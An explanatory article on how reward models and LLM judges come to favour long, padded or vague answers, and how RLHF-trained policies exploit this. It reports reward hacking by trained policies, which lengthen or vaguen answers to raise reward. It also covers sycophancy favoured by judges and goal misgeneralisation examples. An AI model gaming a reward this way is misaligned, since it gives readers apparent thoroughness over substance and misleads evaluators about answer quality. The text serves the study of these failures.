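# Length and apparent thoroughness as learned reward proxies, and their effect on AI research writing

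## What does it mean for a reward model to learn length as a proxy?

Length bias is the tendency of a scoring system to rate an answer by its length rather than by what the extra text adds. It matters for language models because developers train them on scores. Raters compare answers, a reward model learns to predict the raters' verdicts, and training then pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model's score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want but can differ from it.

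Suppose a researcher has two papers that report opposite effects of the same treatment, and asks a model which finding holds up. A good reply might take 200 words to name the finding and explain why, for example that the other trial lost a third of its participants and a larger replication found no effect. Instead, the model writes 4,000 words on the field's history, its main methods and some neighbouring debates, with sixty citations. Somewhere past the middle, a paragraph mentions both papers and calls the evidence mixed. Every sentence may be true, but after twenty minutes of reading, the researcher still doesn't know which finding holds up.

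### From preference pairs to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method (RLHF), describes the standard recipe in three steps. First, developers teach a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect preference pairs, each with two answers to one prompt and a label showing which answer a rater preferred, and use them to train a reward model. The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single score. Third, the language model from the first step, now called the policy, answers a set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. For mathematics and code, developers can often replace the reward model with an automatic check of the result. No such check exists for whether a research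 finding holds up, so training for research writing relies on learned judgement, either from a reward model or from another model that marks a checklist.

A policy that chases the reward without restraint often ends up writing nonsense that happens to score well, as Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note in their survey of the method. Most developers therefore subtract a KL penalty (after Kullback and Leibler), which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the model it started as. The best possible policy under this combined objective has a known form, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, write as

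$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Here x is the prompt, y an answer, r its reward, π_ref the starting model and β the strength of the penalty. Each answer's original probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The penalty limits how far the policy drifts from the starting model, but doesn't ensure that the drift improves its answers.

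A developer can also use a reward model without training the policy further. In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N answers to one prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. If the reward model favours length, the developer will tend to keep longer answers.

Human labels are expensive, so developers often use an LLM judge to compare answers instead. The judge is a language model that receives instructions, a prompt and two answers, and returns a verdict. Developers use judges both to label pairs for training and to rank finished models on benchmarks. Lambert reprints an influential judge prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench that shows how hard it is to keep length out of the comparison. Under its instructions, the judge should consider depth and level of detail but should not let length influence the verdict.

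### How a weak tendency becomes a strong one

The usual reward model rests on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. If answers A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The probability that the chosen response beats the rejected one depends only on the difference between their rewards, so adding the same constant to both changes nothing. Training fits the rewards to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which is equivalent to minimising the average of −ln P(chosen beats rejected) over all pairs.

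The simplest length-biased reward is r = w × L, where L is the answer's length in hundreds of words and w is the only learned parameter. If one answer in every pair is exactly 100 words longer than the other, the difference in reward is always w. If raters pick the longer answer 60% of the time, the loss is lowest when the model also gives that choice a probability of 60%, so w = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405 per 100 words.

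If one answer is 1,000 words longer than the other, the difference in reward is 4.05, and the formula predicts that the longer answer wins 98% of the time. Each extra 100 words multiplies the odds by 1.5, so the prediction rises from 69% at 200 extra words to 88% at 500, and the odds reach about 58 to 1 at 1,000. No rater in the example saw a pair with a 1,000-word difference. They may have liked one more illustration in a short answer but would have hated ten more. A preference that levels off or reverses after 150 extra words would have produced the same 60%.

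A routine test on held-out data doesn't reveal the problem either. On fresh pairs with the same 100-word gap, the length-only reward picks the winner 60% of the time, just as it did in training. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) explains that reward models in general can learn a shortcut that looks nearly perfect on held-out data of the same kind but fails on other data. Training the policy moves its outputs away from the reward model's training data, and Casper and colleagues observe that reward models tend to be inaccurate there.

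Under the KL formula with β at 0.05, the value Shen and colleagues used, the toy reward multiplies the relative probability of an answer 100 words longer by about 3,300. A real run stops well short of that optimum, and a real reward has other terms that counteract the length term. The size of w still matters a good deal. Lamparth and colleagues point out that two reward models can rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different policies, because the optimum depends on how far apart the scores are.

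In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found something close to the toy case in real reward models, even though these are large neural networks that need not extrapolate linearly. They first measured how often the longer answer was preferred in three sets of preference pairs. They then trained a reward model on each set, sampled eight answers per prompt from a policy, and computed the correlation between length and reward within each group of eight.

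| Preference data | Longer answer preferred | Correlation of reward with length |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (open questions, human labels) | 55.7% | 0.72 |
| Stack (technical questions, upvotes) | 59.6% | 0.55 |
| RLCD (dialogue, machine-made labels) | 63.1% | 0.67 |

Raters preferred the longer answer least often in WebGPT, yet the reward model trained on it showed the strongest correlation with length. The two columns aren't directly comparable, because a reward based only on length would show a correlation of 1 whether raters had picked the longer answer 51% or 99% of the time. The right-hand column is better read as a sign of how little else affected the score. On WebGPT very little else did, and the reward model agreed with the human labels on only 61.5% of test pairs.

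Singhal and colleagues also followed individual preference pairs through training, and the results suggest how a reward model comes to favor length. Most pairs stayed near zero confidence, meaning that the model hardly learned to tell the two answers apart. The longer answer had usually won in the pairs it ranked confidently and correctly, while the shorter answer had usually won in those it ranked confidently but wrongly. They interpret this to mean that the model learns much of its behavior from a small set of easy, length-biased examples. That explanation fits the pattern, but it is an inference from the training record.

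Later reward models show the same tendency. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.53 between length and reward for a standard Bradley-Terry model, although its training data had no explicit preference for length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.37 and 0.27 for two recent models whose developers had trained them to have no length bias. The test sets and types of correlation differ, so the lower figures don't show that length bias is declining.

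### Needed length, padding and apparent thoroughness

Some length is necessary. Without the sentences on the lost participants and the replication, the researcher would have to take the verdict on trust. Padding is text that a writer could remove without loss to the reader who asked. What counts as padding therefore depends on the reader. A history of the field is padding to a specialist but might be what a new student mainly wants.

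Apparent thoroughness is distinct from length. It consists of signs of completeness, such as many topics, headings or citations, which an answer can have whether or not it answers the question. Longer answers often have more of these signs, but an answer can gain them without getting longer. For example, a writer can replace three developed arguments with twelve brief mentions in the same number of words, producing a text that looks more complete but covers each point in less depth. Apparent thoroughness is hard to detect because genuine thoroughness produces the same signs.

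Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate some of these experimentally. They split the quality that a judge perceives into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers matters like correctness and consistency and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which they estimated using conditional entropy. GPT-4 judged altered versions of its own answers against the ordinary ones. Answers repeated three times lost more often than they won, as did answers padded with broad, unrelated detail. Answers that covered every relevant aspect in detail beat the ordinary ones, which beat concise ones.

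Crude padding, at least, does not fool this judge. But information mass includes information the reader has no use for, and the researcher's 4,000-word survey contains a lot of information. Hu and colleagues then wrote a prompt that asks for a "richly detailed" response exploring all of a topic's dimensions. It raised GPT-4's win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 70% on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. GPT-4 judged the responses, so the result doesn't show whether the people who wrote the instructions wanted every dimension covered.

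Measuring padding directly requires knowing how long a sufficient answer would be. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) chose over 300 prompts that need only a short reply, such as a factual question with a stable answer or a coding task that one line solves. They wrote a minimal sufficient answer for each prompt and counted the characters in each model's reply beyond that length. The median excess varied by an order of magnitude across 76 models. A question about conflicting findings has no single minimal answer to measure against, because the amount of reasoning a reader needs depends on what the reader already knows.

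Making the reward blind to length is a problematic fix because length is partly informative. A bare "the second one" is a worse reply to the researcher than 200 words that give the reasons, and over that range longer answers do tend to be better. Singhal and colleagues grant that optimising for length may be legitimate, because length can reflect how informative an answer is. A reward that penalised every word would push the policy towards giving verdicts without reasons.

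Preference pairs alone cannot show whether an answer won because of its length, since a label records which answer won but not why. "More evidence on the question", "more topics" and "more words" may all fit the same labels. Lamparth and colleagues point out that many different rewards explain the same preference data, and that collecting more of it does not remove the ambiguity. They call a feature spurious if the true reward does not depend on it among answers to the same prompt that match on every other listed feature. By that definition, length will count as relevant whenever the list omits whatever made the longer answers better, and a feature like "contains the evidence this reader needed" is hard to list.

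### A wrong reward or a wrong goal

When the researcher gets the survey instead of the direct answer, the fault may lie in the reward or in how the policy generalised. If the reward wrongly scored the survey above the direct answer and the policy learned to produce what scored well, that is reward hacking. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward was right on every training example but the policy still picked up a habit that fails on new questions. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines it as competent pursuit of an undesired goal that works in training and fails in new situations. "Goal" here means only a task that the behaviour fits, and the definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally or desire anything.

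*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the standard example of a game-playing agent that earns reward if and only if it collects a coin. During training, collecting the coin and reaching the end of the level happen together, so the agent learns to run to the end. It keeps doing so when reaching the end no longer means collecting the coin, even though the reward was correct throughout.

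The length bias described so far is a flaw in the reward model. This flaw can arise through misgeneralisation. Casper and colleagues warn that a reward model can become a poor proxy even when every label is correct, because it fits the labels using the wrong feature. The policy is then trained on a wrong reward, and if it writes longer answers to increase that reward, it is reward hacking. Goal misgeneralisation would describe the policy if, for example, nearly all its training prompts had called for broad overviews, the reward had correctly favoured broad answers, and the policy then wrote overviews for narrow questions too.

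In principle, one can tell a faulty reward from a misgeneralised policy by having the reward model score both the survey and the 200-word reply. If the survey scores higher, the reward is at fault. If the short reply scores higher and the policy writes the survey anyway, the policy has misgeneralised. Both can happen at once, and real cases are often hard to classify. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences, which gave detailed advice on shoplifting. It may have learned "provide an informative answer" from harmless questions and applied it to harmful ones. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first during training, so the reward may have favoured such answers. Shah and colleagues leave the case undecided.

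Singhal and colleagues tried changes at several stages of training and identified the reward model as the main source of length bias. The source matters because correcting the reward removes the incentive to write surveys but cannot by itself undo a habit the policy formed when the reward was already correct. For such habits, Shah and colleagues suggest more varied training situations, which here would mean including many narrow questions for which a short answer is best.

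## Why do raters score longer text higher?

People sometimes rate a longer text higher even when the added words contain nothing new. *Peer reviews of peer reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh et al., 2025) provides the clearest evidence, from a randomised trial at the machine learning conference NeurIPS 2022. In the trial, researchers rated peer reviews, so the results are more relevant to research writing than those of most studies of chatbot answers.

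### Padding a peer review

Goldberg and colleagues picked ten submitted papers, chose one review of each at random and wrote a longer version by hand. They turned the heading of each text box into an opening sentence, repeated the summary in other sections, wrote out the reviewer's multiple-choice answers as prose and copied in the paper's abstract. This raised the average length from 268 words to 755 without changing the reviewers' comments on the papers.

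The 458 evaluators had all served at the conference, 334 as reviewers and 124 as meta-reviewers, who oversee the reviewing of many papers. None had handled the paper they were given. Each received the paper with either the original review or the padded one, chosen at random, and was not told that the experiment was about length. The original reviews averaged 3.73 for overall quality on a seven-point scale, and the padded ones averaged 4.29.

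To express the effect as a probability, Goldberg and colleagues compared every score for a padded review with every score for the original version of the same review:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in which the padded version scored higher} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

If length had no effect, τ would be 0.5. It was 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.60 to 0.69. Authors in the same study scored reviews that recommended accepting their own papers 1.41 points above similar reviews that recommended rejection. Adding nearly 500 words of filler raised a review's score by about 40% as much as a favourable verdict did.

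The evaluators also rated four criteria, each on a five-point scale.

| Score | τ | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|
| Overall, all evaluators | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Overall, reviewers | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Overall, meta-reviewers | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Coverage | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Constructiveness | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Substantiation | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| Understanding | 0.57 | 0.25 |

Padding raised every score, especially the one for coverage, which rated whether the review "covers all the required aspects". Coverage scores rose by about a fifth of the scale's range, compared with less than a tenth for overall quality. The padded reviews had more text under each heading but addressed no more aspects of the paper than the originals, so the padding added little beyond apparent thoroughness. Padding raised meta-reviewers' scores less than reviewers', but the meta-reviewers' confidence interval for τ (0.52 to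 0.71) contains the reviewers' entire interval, so the trial gives no good reason to think that seniority reduces the bias.

The evaluators were volunteers whose scores had no consequences, and they might have read more carefully if a prize had depended on the result. Ten reviews is also a small sample, and the confidence intervals reflect variation among evaluators but not among reviews, so another ten reviews might show a larger or smaller effect. The copied abstract may have helped some evaluators slightly in following a review of an unfamiliar paper, although they had the paper itself. That help can hardly explain why they also found the padded reviews more constructive.

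### Effort, checking and omissions

Outside an experiment, longer reviews might score higher because they are better. Goldberg and colleagues mention earlier research in which accepted articles with longer reviews later received more citations. The trial rules out that explanation because the two versions differed only in padding, but several others remain.

Evaluators may treat length as a sign of effort. They can't see how carefully a reviewer read the paper, but careless reviewers often write little, so a long review suggests care. If evaluators reason this way, they should score a long review higher on every criterion, including those unrelated to the padding.

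Checking content also takes effort. An evaluator has to read all of a 755-word review and compare its parts with each other and with the abstract to discover that most of it adds nothing. Someone who skims will see text under every heading and may assume it is useful.

Evaluators may also score longer reviews higher because they worry that a short one has missed something, especially when they don't know the paper well. If so, length should raise coverage scores in particular.

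A fear of omissions could explain the large gain in coverage scores, while the gains on the other criteria look more like general credit for effort. But evaluators who skim because checking takes effort could produce both patterns, since they can mistake repetition for coverage and substance. The trial varied only length and collected scores without reasons, so it can't separate these explanations. In a further experiment, researchers could tell evaluators how long the reviewer had worked, highlight the repeated passages, or supply a list of points that a complete review must address. If highlighting the repetition removed most of the score gain, the effort of checking would be the most likely cause.

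The answer would matter to anyone who collects preference pairs, because a list of required points might reassure raters who worry about omissions but would do less for raters who don't have time to read. In the case of the researcher with two conflicting papers, a rater might prefer the 4,000-word survey for all three reasons. It looks like more work than the 200-word reply, it seems less likely to have left something out, and the rater needs twenty minutes to find that it doesn't answer the question.

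### The length confound in early summarisation work

Length was already a problem in one of the first large experiments with human feedback. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) used human preferences and a reward model to train a policy that summarises Reddit posts. Labellers preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the posters' own about 70% of the time, but the policy had learned to write longer summaries. Adjusting for length lowered the figure by about five points, to 65%. Length also explained about a third of the policy's advantage over a model of the same size that had only learned to imitate human summaries. Length had these effects even though summaries were limited to 48 tokens, or roughly 35 words.

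These longer summaries, unlike the padded reviews, could contain more of what the reader needed, so the five points do not measure length bias alone. The instructions also encouraged labellers to value content over brevity by listing conciseness fifth among six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of weight. When labellers scored separate aspects of quality, the trained policies improved most on coverage.

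Labellers sometimes seem to have had good reason to worry about omissions. Stiennon and colleagues were surprised to find that labellers rated the first three sentences of a news article above the highlights that the news site had published as its summary. The three sentences were about 50% longer, and adjusting for length cut the gap from 0.69 points to 0.14 on a seven-point scale. The researchers then examined 20 comparisons in which a labeller had strongly preferred the three sentences, and found that the highlights had left out a key point of the article in 13 of them. People who have seen short texts omit key points may come to distrust all short texts, even complete ones.

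Stiennon and colleagues found that their larger reward model was more biased towards long summaries than the people it learned from. They asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits, some of which made the summary shorter. Other people preferred the shortened versions to the originals 76.4% of the time, but the reward model preferred them only 62.6% of the time.

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a later OpenAI project, asked labellers to treat each summary's length as its budget and judge which summary used its budget better. Under this instruction, length had an insignificant effect on quality. The project had no comparison group with ordinary instructions, so the wording may not fully explain the result. Still, it suggests that part of the preference for length depends on what raters think they should reward. A drawback for research writing is that a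 rater judging how well a survey used its 4,000 words no longer considers whether the researcher needed that many.

### Do LLM judges reward length or completeness?

LLM judges now supply many of the labels that people used to provide. In an earlier version of their paper, Goldberg and colleagues (2023) note that these judges tend to favour longer responses and that this can push models trained on their labels towards long answers. The explanations for human raters don't fully apply to LLM judges, which process every word and so don't skim as a tired evaluator might. They may have learned to associate length with effort from the human writing and ratings in their training data, but this is hard to test directly.

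A judge that picks the longer of two answers may be responding to its length or to its completeness. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used two kinds of pairs to distinguish these explanations. In 50 expansion pairs, a short answer averaging 64 words appeared beside a version averaging 178 words that a language model had elaborated without adding facts. An unbiased judge should call a tie, and the bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. In 25 truncation pairs, a full answer of about 485 words appeared beside a copy cut off after about 182. Here the longer answer is more complete, and a good judge should choose it.

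Both sets are needed because a judge can do well on either one by looking only at length. A judge that always picks the longer answer gets a perfect score on truncation pairs, and one that always picks the shorter answer appears to detect filler on expansion pairs. A judge that recognises completeness should choose the full answer over the truncated one, and should either prefer the original answer to the expanded one or have no preference.

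| Judge | Expansion bias | Truncation accuracy | Expansion bias with step-by-step reasoning | Expansion bias with reasoning and rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 0.88 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 1.00 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 1.00 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.96 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 1.00 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

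The first two columns come from a minimal prompt. Llama and the two Gemini models favoured the longer answers on expansion pairs. Their high accuracy on truncation pairs is hard to interpret, because a preference for length would also produce it. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the expanded answers lower but still chose the full answer in all 25 truncation pairs, so it wasn't simply favouring short text. GPT-4o showed nearly the same pattern.

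Claude's result is fragile, though. A score of −0.12 on 50 pairs is a margin of six verdicts, and the score turned positive when Soumik asked for step-by-step reasoning or added a rubric that included completeness and depth of reasoning. The rubric version, which also ran each comparison in both orders, raised Claude's agreement with human labels on MT-Bench from 58% to 69.5%. So a change that brings a judge closer to human raters can evidently also make it favour length more.

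The expansion pairs are also flawed, because in 16 of the 50 the expansion was shorter than the original. Soumik scored each verdict by actual length, so in those pairs the longer answer was the original, and a preference for it doesn't show a preference for added filler.

Formatting had a larger effect than length in the same study. Soumik gave the judges identical content in plain prose and in markdown, a markup for headings, bullet points and bold type. On the same scale from −1 to 1, the preference for markdown was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Claude and 0.10 for GPT-4o. In a small human comparison, two annotators read 30 of the pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it in at least 73% of them. Claude's results suggest that a judge can avoid favouring longer text and still favour text that looks organised.

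### Newer judges

The models in Soumik's test are more than a year old, and newer results look different. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges in March and April 2026, including all five of Soumik's. On MT-Bench, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict stayed below 0.011 for every judge. It was 0.001 for Llama 3.3-70B, which had the strongest bias on Soumik's expansion pairs.

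These findings don't necessarily conflict. Norman and colleagues used ordinary answers, where a longer one may win because it explains more or lose because it rambles, and the two effects can cancel out. Expansion pairs hold the facts roughly constant, so they can show a preference that the correlation misses. It is also a little odd that all 21 correlations are so low, since chance alone would often produce larger ones in a sample of MT-Bench's size (2,391 comparisons). Norman and colleagues warn against generalising beyond their single prompt and measure.

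More recent evidence suggests that language models used as judges can penalise padding too much. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, took pairs of correct answers to 500 mathematics and science questions, one clearer than the other, and padded either the worse answer or the better one. If only the worse answer were padded, a judge biased against padding would look accurate. The prompt told every judge to ignore length. GPT-3.5 Turbo still rewarded padding, while all five 2026 models tested, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, penalised it. Padding the better answer changed more than 5 in 100 of the 2026 models' verdicts beyond what chance would explain.

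Lukassen and colleagues count this as a bias, but some of the changed verdicts may be reasonable. The better answer's main advantage was its clarity, and padding reduces clarity. A researcher with limited time might also prefer the plainer answer without the filler.

The padding in the 4,000-word survey consists of true but unhelpful facts rather than empty elaboration. Neither Soumik nor Lukassen and colleagues tested this kind of padding.

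Current judges can fail to notice that part of an answer is missing. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reports a check on answers from an AI dental hygiene coach. GPT-6.1 Sol gave 35 truncated answers an average completeness score of 0.807, slightly above the 0.781 it gave 365 intact ones. The two groups weren't matched, and answers often break off because they are running long, so the truncated ones may have covered more material before they stopped. Even so, GPT-6.1 Sol's completeness scores didn't reveal the missing endings, although it was one of the judges that penalised padding.

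## What happens when a model is trained on a reward that favours length?

The model's answers get longer, and most of the reward it gains may come from the added length. Singhal and colleagues showed this in 2023 with 7-billion-parameter Llama models that are now obsolete. They trained a policy against each of their three length-biased reward models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for this. The average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230 on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

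Sample answers suggest what the extra length added. Asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the starting model for WebGPT gave one sentence about muscle memory. The trained policy suggested muscle control, discomfort, fear of injury and personal choice, added that some medical conditions cause more movement at night, and concluded that it is mostly a matter of choice and comfort. Asked which mixture a strong magnet can separate, the starting model wrongly chose paper and plastic cups, while the trained policy correctly chose iron and aluminium nails and then went through the other options one by one. Some of the longer answers were therefore also better, so average length alone can't show how much of the reward came from better answers.

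### How much of the reward came from length

To separate the two, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers from before and after training into groups by length, each 20 tokens wide, and compared average rewards within each group. They call the weighted average of these differences the non-length reward gain:

$$\text{NRG} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\left(\bar r_b^{\,\text{after}} - \bar r_b^{\,\text{before}}\right)$$

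Here b is a length group, n_b is the number of answers in that group, N is the total number of answers and r̄ is an average reward. If a policy earned more reward only by writing longer answers, the averages within each group would stay the same and the non-length gain would be zero.

| Preference data | Total reward gain | Non-length gain | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
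| Stack | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

The 2% figure for WebGPT is rough because training lengthened the answers so much that few groups contained answers from both before and after. With a KL penalty three times as strong, the trained policy averaged 120 tokens and overlapped more with the starting model. The total gain then fell to 0.20, of which only about 15% was independent of length. Stack's share may be higher partly because its starting answers were already close to the length limit, which left the policy less room to earn reward by writing more.

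### A reward that measures only length

The trained policies did beat their starting models in direct comparisons. To see whether this required anything the reward models had learned besides length, Singhal and colleagues replaced them with a formula that ignores content:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

This reward is highest when an answer is L tokens long, and they set L to 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. They trained one policy with the usual KL penalty and one without it. As a cruder comparison, they sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest. The table shows each method's win rate against the starting model, followed by the average length of its answers in tokens.

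| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 58%, 230 | 58%, 257 | 63%, 94 |
| Length-only reward | 56%, 118 | 59%, 252 | 64%, 98 |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53%, 167 | 58%, 248 | 51%, 163 |
| Longest of eight answers | 48%, 141 | 57%, 249 | 52%, 117 |

Policies trained on the length-only reward did about as well as those trained on the learned reward on all three datasets. The win rates come from AlpacaFarm, which simulates human annotators with OpenAI models, and Singhal and colleagues caution that this judge may favour length. If so, length would have raised the win rates of both sets of policies.

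A biased judge can't be the whole explanation, though. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons, while the length-only policy won 56% with 118 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty explains the difference. Repetitive filler is improbable under the starting model, so a policy that must write more while staying close to that model may learn to write more descriptive text. Removing the penalty lowered the win rate on WebGPT and RLCD, even though the answers became longer. Either way, beating the starting model is weak evidence that a reward model has learned what a good answer contains, since a policy rewarded only for length can also beat it.

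### Attempts to stop the growth

Singhal and colleagues tried seven changes to the process. Four were to the PPO stage: tripling the KL penalty, rescaling the reward using its running mean and spread, adding a length penalty to the reward, and replacing overlong answers with others from the same batch. The other three were to the reward model's training data: balancing the pairs so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, adding pairs in which an answer to the prompt beats an answer to a different prompt, and dropping about half the pairs based on how confidently an earlier reward model had ranked them.

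The next table gives average length in tokens and the win rate against the standard PPO policy. "Failed" means the reward didn't rise during training.

| Change | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| Standard PPO | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Rescaled reward | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
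| Length penalty | failed | failed | 72, 44% |
| Overlong answers swapped | 127, 48% | failed | failed |
| Balanced pairs | no result | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
| Mismatched pairs added | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |
| Pairs dropped by confidence | 141, 44% | 244, 44% | 97, 50% |

No change worked on every dataset. Rescaling the reward on WebGPT shortened the average answer by about 100 tokens with no detectable drop in the judge's preference, but on RLCD that preference fell by nine points. None of the four changes to PPO brought answers back to their starting length. The length penalty often stopped the reward from rising at all, as one would expect if the policy had few ways to increase it other than writing longer answers.

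Balancing the pairs so that the data no longer favoured longer answers had mixed results. On Stack, the answers shrank to 148 tokens, compared with the starting model's 203, and beat standard PPO 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model agreed with the human labels on only 52.6% of test pairs, barely better than chance. On RLCD, the reward still had a 0.62 correlation with length. An imbalance in the labels is evidently one cause of length bias, but it can't be the only one.

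Adding mismatched pairs to the training data halved the correlation between length and reward on WebGPT, to 0.35, even though the method wasn't aimed at length. It didn't make the reward model less accurate. Perhaps the easy new examples gave the model something other than length to learn from.

Whether reinforcement learning lengthens answers depends on the reward. Singhal and colleagues also trained a reward model on harmlessness, for which a brief refusal often scores well. Its scores correlated with length at around −0.3, and the policy's answers didn't get longer. Some newer reward models have the opposite bias and give lower scores to long answers even when they are correct. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) found that a policy trained on such a score wrote shorter answers.

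### Vague answers of the same length

A reward can also favour answers that merely look complete, and holding length constant doesn't fix that. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* with pairs of answers that differ mainly in one of five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. For each pair, a language model rewrote an ordinary answer to have more of the feature, then rewrote the result to have less. They compared the two rewrites with each other, so any side effects of machine rewriting should appear in both.

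They made 100 pairs for each feature and gave them to four reward models and three LLM judges. Three people also judged each pair, and their majority verdict counted as the human preference.

The reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. The reward models chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people, so they showed little preference either way on jargon, which readers disliked. They chose the vaguer version in about 61% of pairs, also far more often than people did. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's in more than half of the pairs, which is worse than chance.

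The results were different for the other two features, structure and sycophancy. Reward models and people both strongly preferred structured answers, and reward models favoured sycophantic answers roughly as much as people did. But the LLM judges chose the sycophantic version in about 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

People disliked longer answers here, although padding raised scores in the peer-review trial at NeurIPS. The results probably differ partly because each NeurIPS evaluator saw only one version of a review, whereas Bharadwaj and colleagues showed both answers side by side, which makes it much easier to notice that the longer one adds nothing. The questions also differed, since theirs were one-sentence queries to a chatbot.

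All four reward models were trained on the same public set of preference pairs, so Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of them. When only one answer in a pair was structured, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Training on these imbalances could lead a reward model to score answers with either feature more highly.

Human choices in the training data don't fully explain the reward model's preferences. For length and vagueness, the correlation with those choices was about the same as in the rewritten pairs, where people tended to prefer the shorter and more specific versions. Across all five features in the rewritten pairs, the average correlation was −0.12 with human preferences and +0.36 with the reward model's. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models amplify subtle patterns in their data. It is hard to see which pattern would lead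 to a preference for vagueness, unless vague answers resembled the winning ones in some other way.

Vagueness matters most for research writing, because it is close to apparent thoroughness with length held fixed. Bharadwaj and colleagues used 78 human-written questions about research on language technology, plus 22 similar generated ones. They requested a vague version, an overview that "sounds comprehensive" because it touches on many aspects without explaining them, and a specific version of roughly the same length, with more depth on the single most relevant aspect.

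One question was how researchers have studied the generation of clarifying questions. The specific answer described the shift to transformer models and how developers fine-tune them on ambiguous dialogues. The vague answer listed objectives, data, approaches, types, assessment, applications, challenges and future directions, with a phrase or two on each. Most people preferred the specific answer, but the reward model scored the vague one higher. A researcher who asks which of two conflicting findings holds up could get the same kind of overview in 200 words or 4,000, and a reward corrected only for length would not penalise its vagueness.

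This evidence has some weaknesses. The vague answer in the example is a list of labelled points while the specific one is prose, so the reward model's bias towards structure may partly explain its choice. Three of the researchers supplied the human labels for vagueness because the questions needed expertise. They agreed with each other more than the recruited annotators did on other features, but they knew what the experiment was about. Bharadwaj and colleagues also didn't train a policy on these rewards, so we can only infer that such training would produce vaguer answers, though the inference is natural given what happened with length.

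Researchers tried retraining the reward models on pairs in which the losing answer had been made worse in one way. This worked fairly well for vagueness. The reward models chose the vague answer less often, by about 30 points, and their disagreement with people fell by 23 points. For length, the rate of choosing the longer answer fell by 15 points, but disagreement fell by only 3.4, with a confidence interval that easily includes zero. A reward model can apparently stop favouring length on average and still be wrong about which long answers are worth reading. Checklists are another attempt to reward content, but a checklist that gives a point for each topic mentioned could favour the same vague overviews.

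### Length effects in DPO

Some of the growth in length can come from the training algorithm. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It rearranges the KL formula for the best policy so that the policy's probabilities define the reward. An answer's implicit reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model, plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt.

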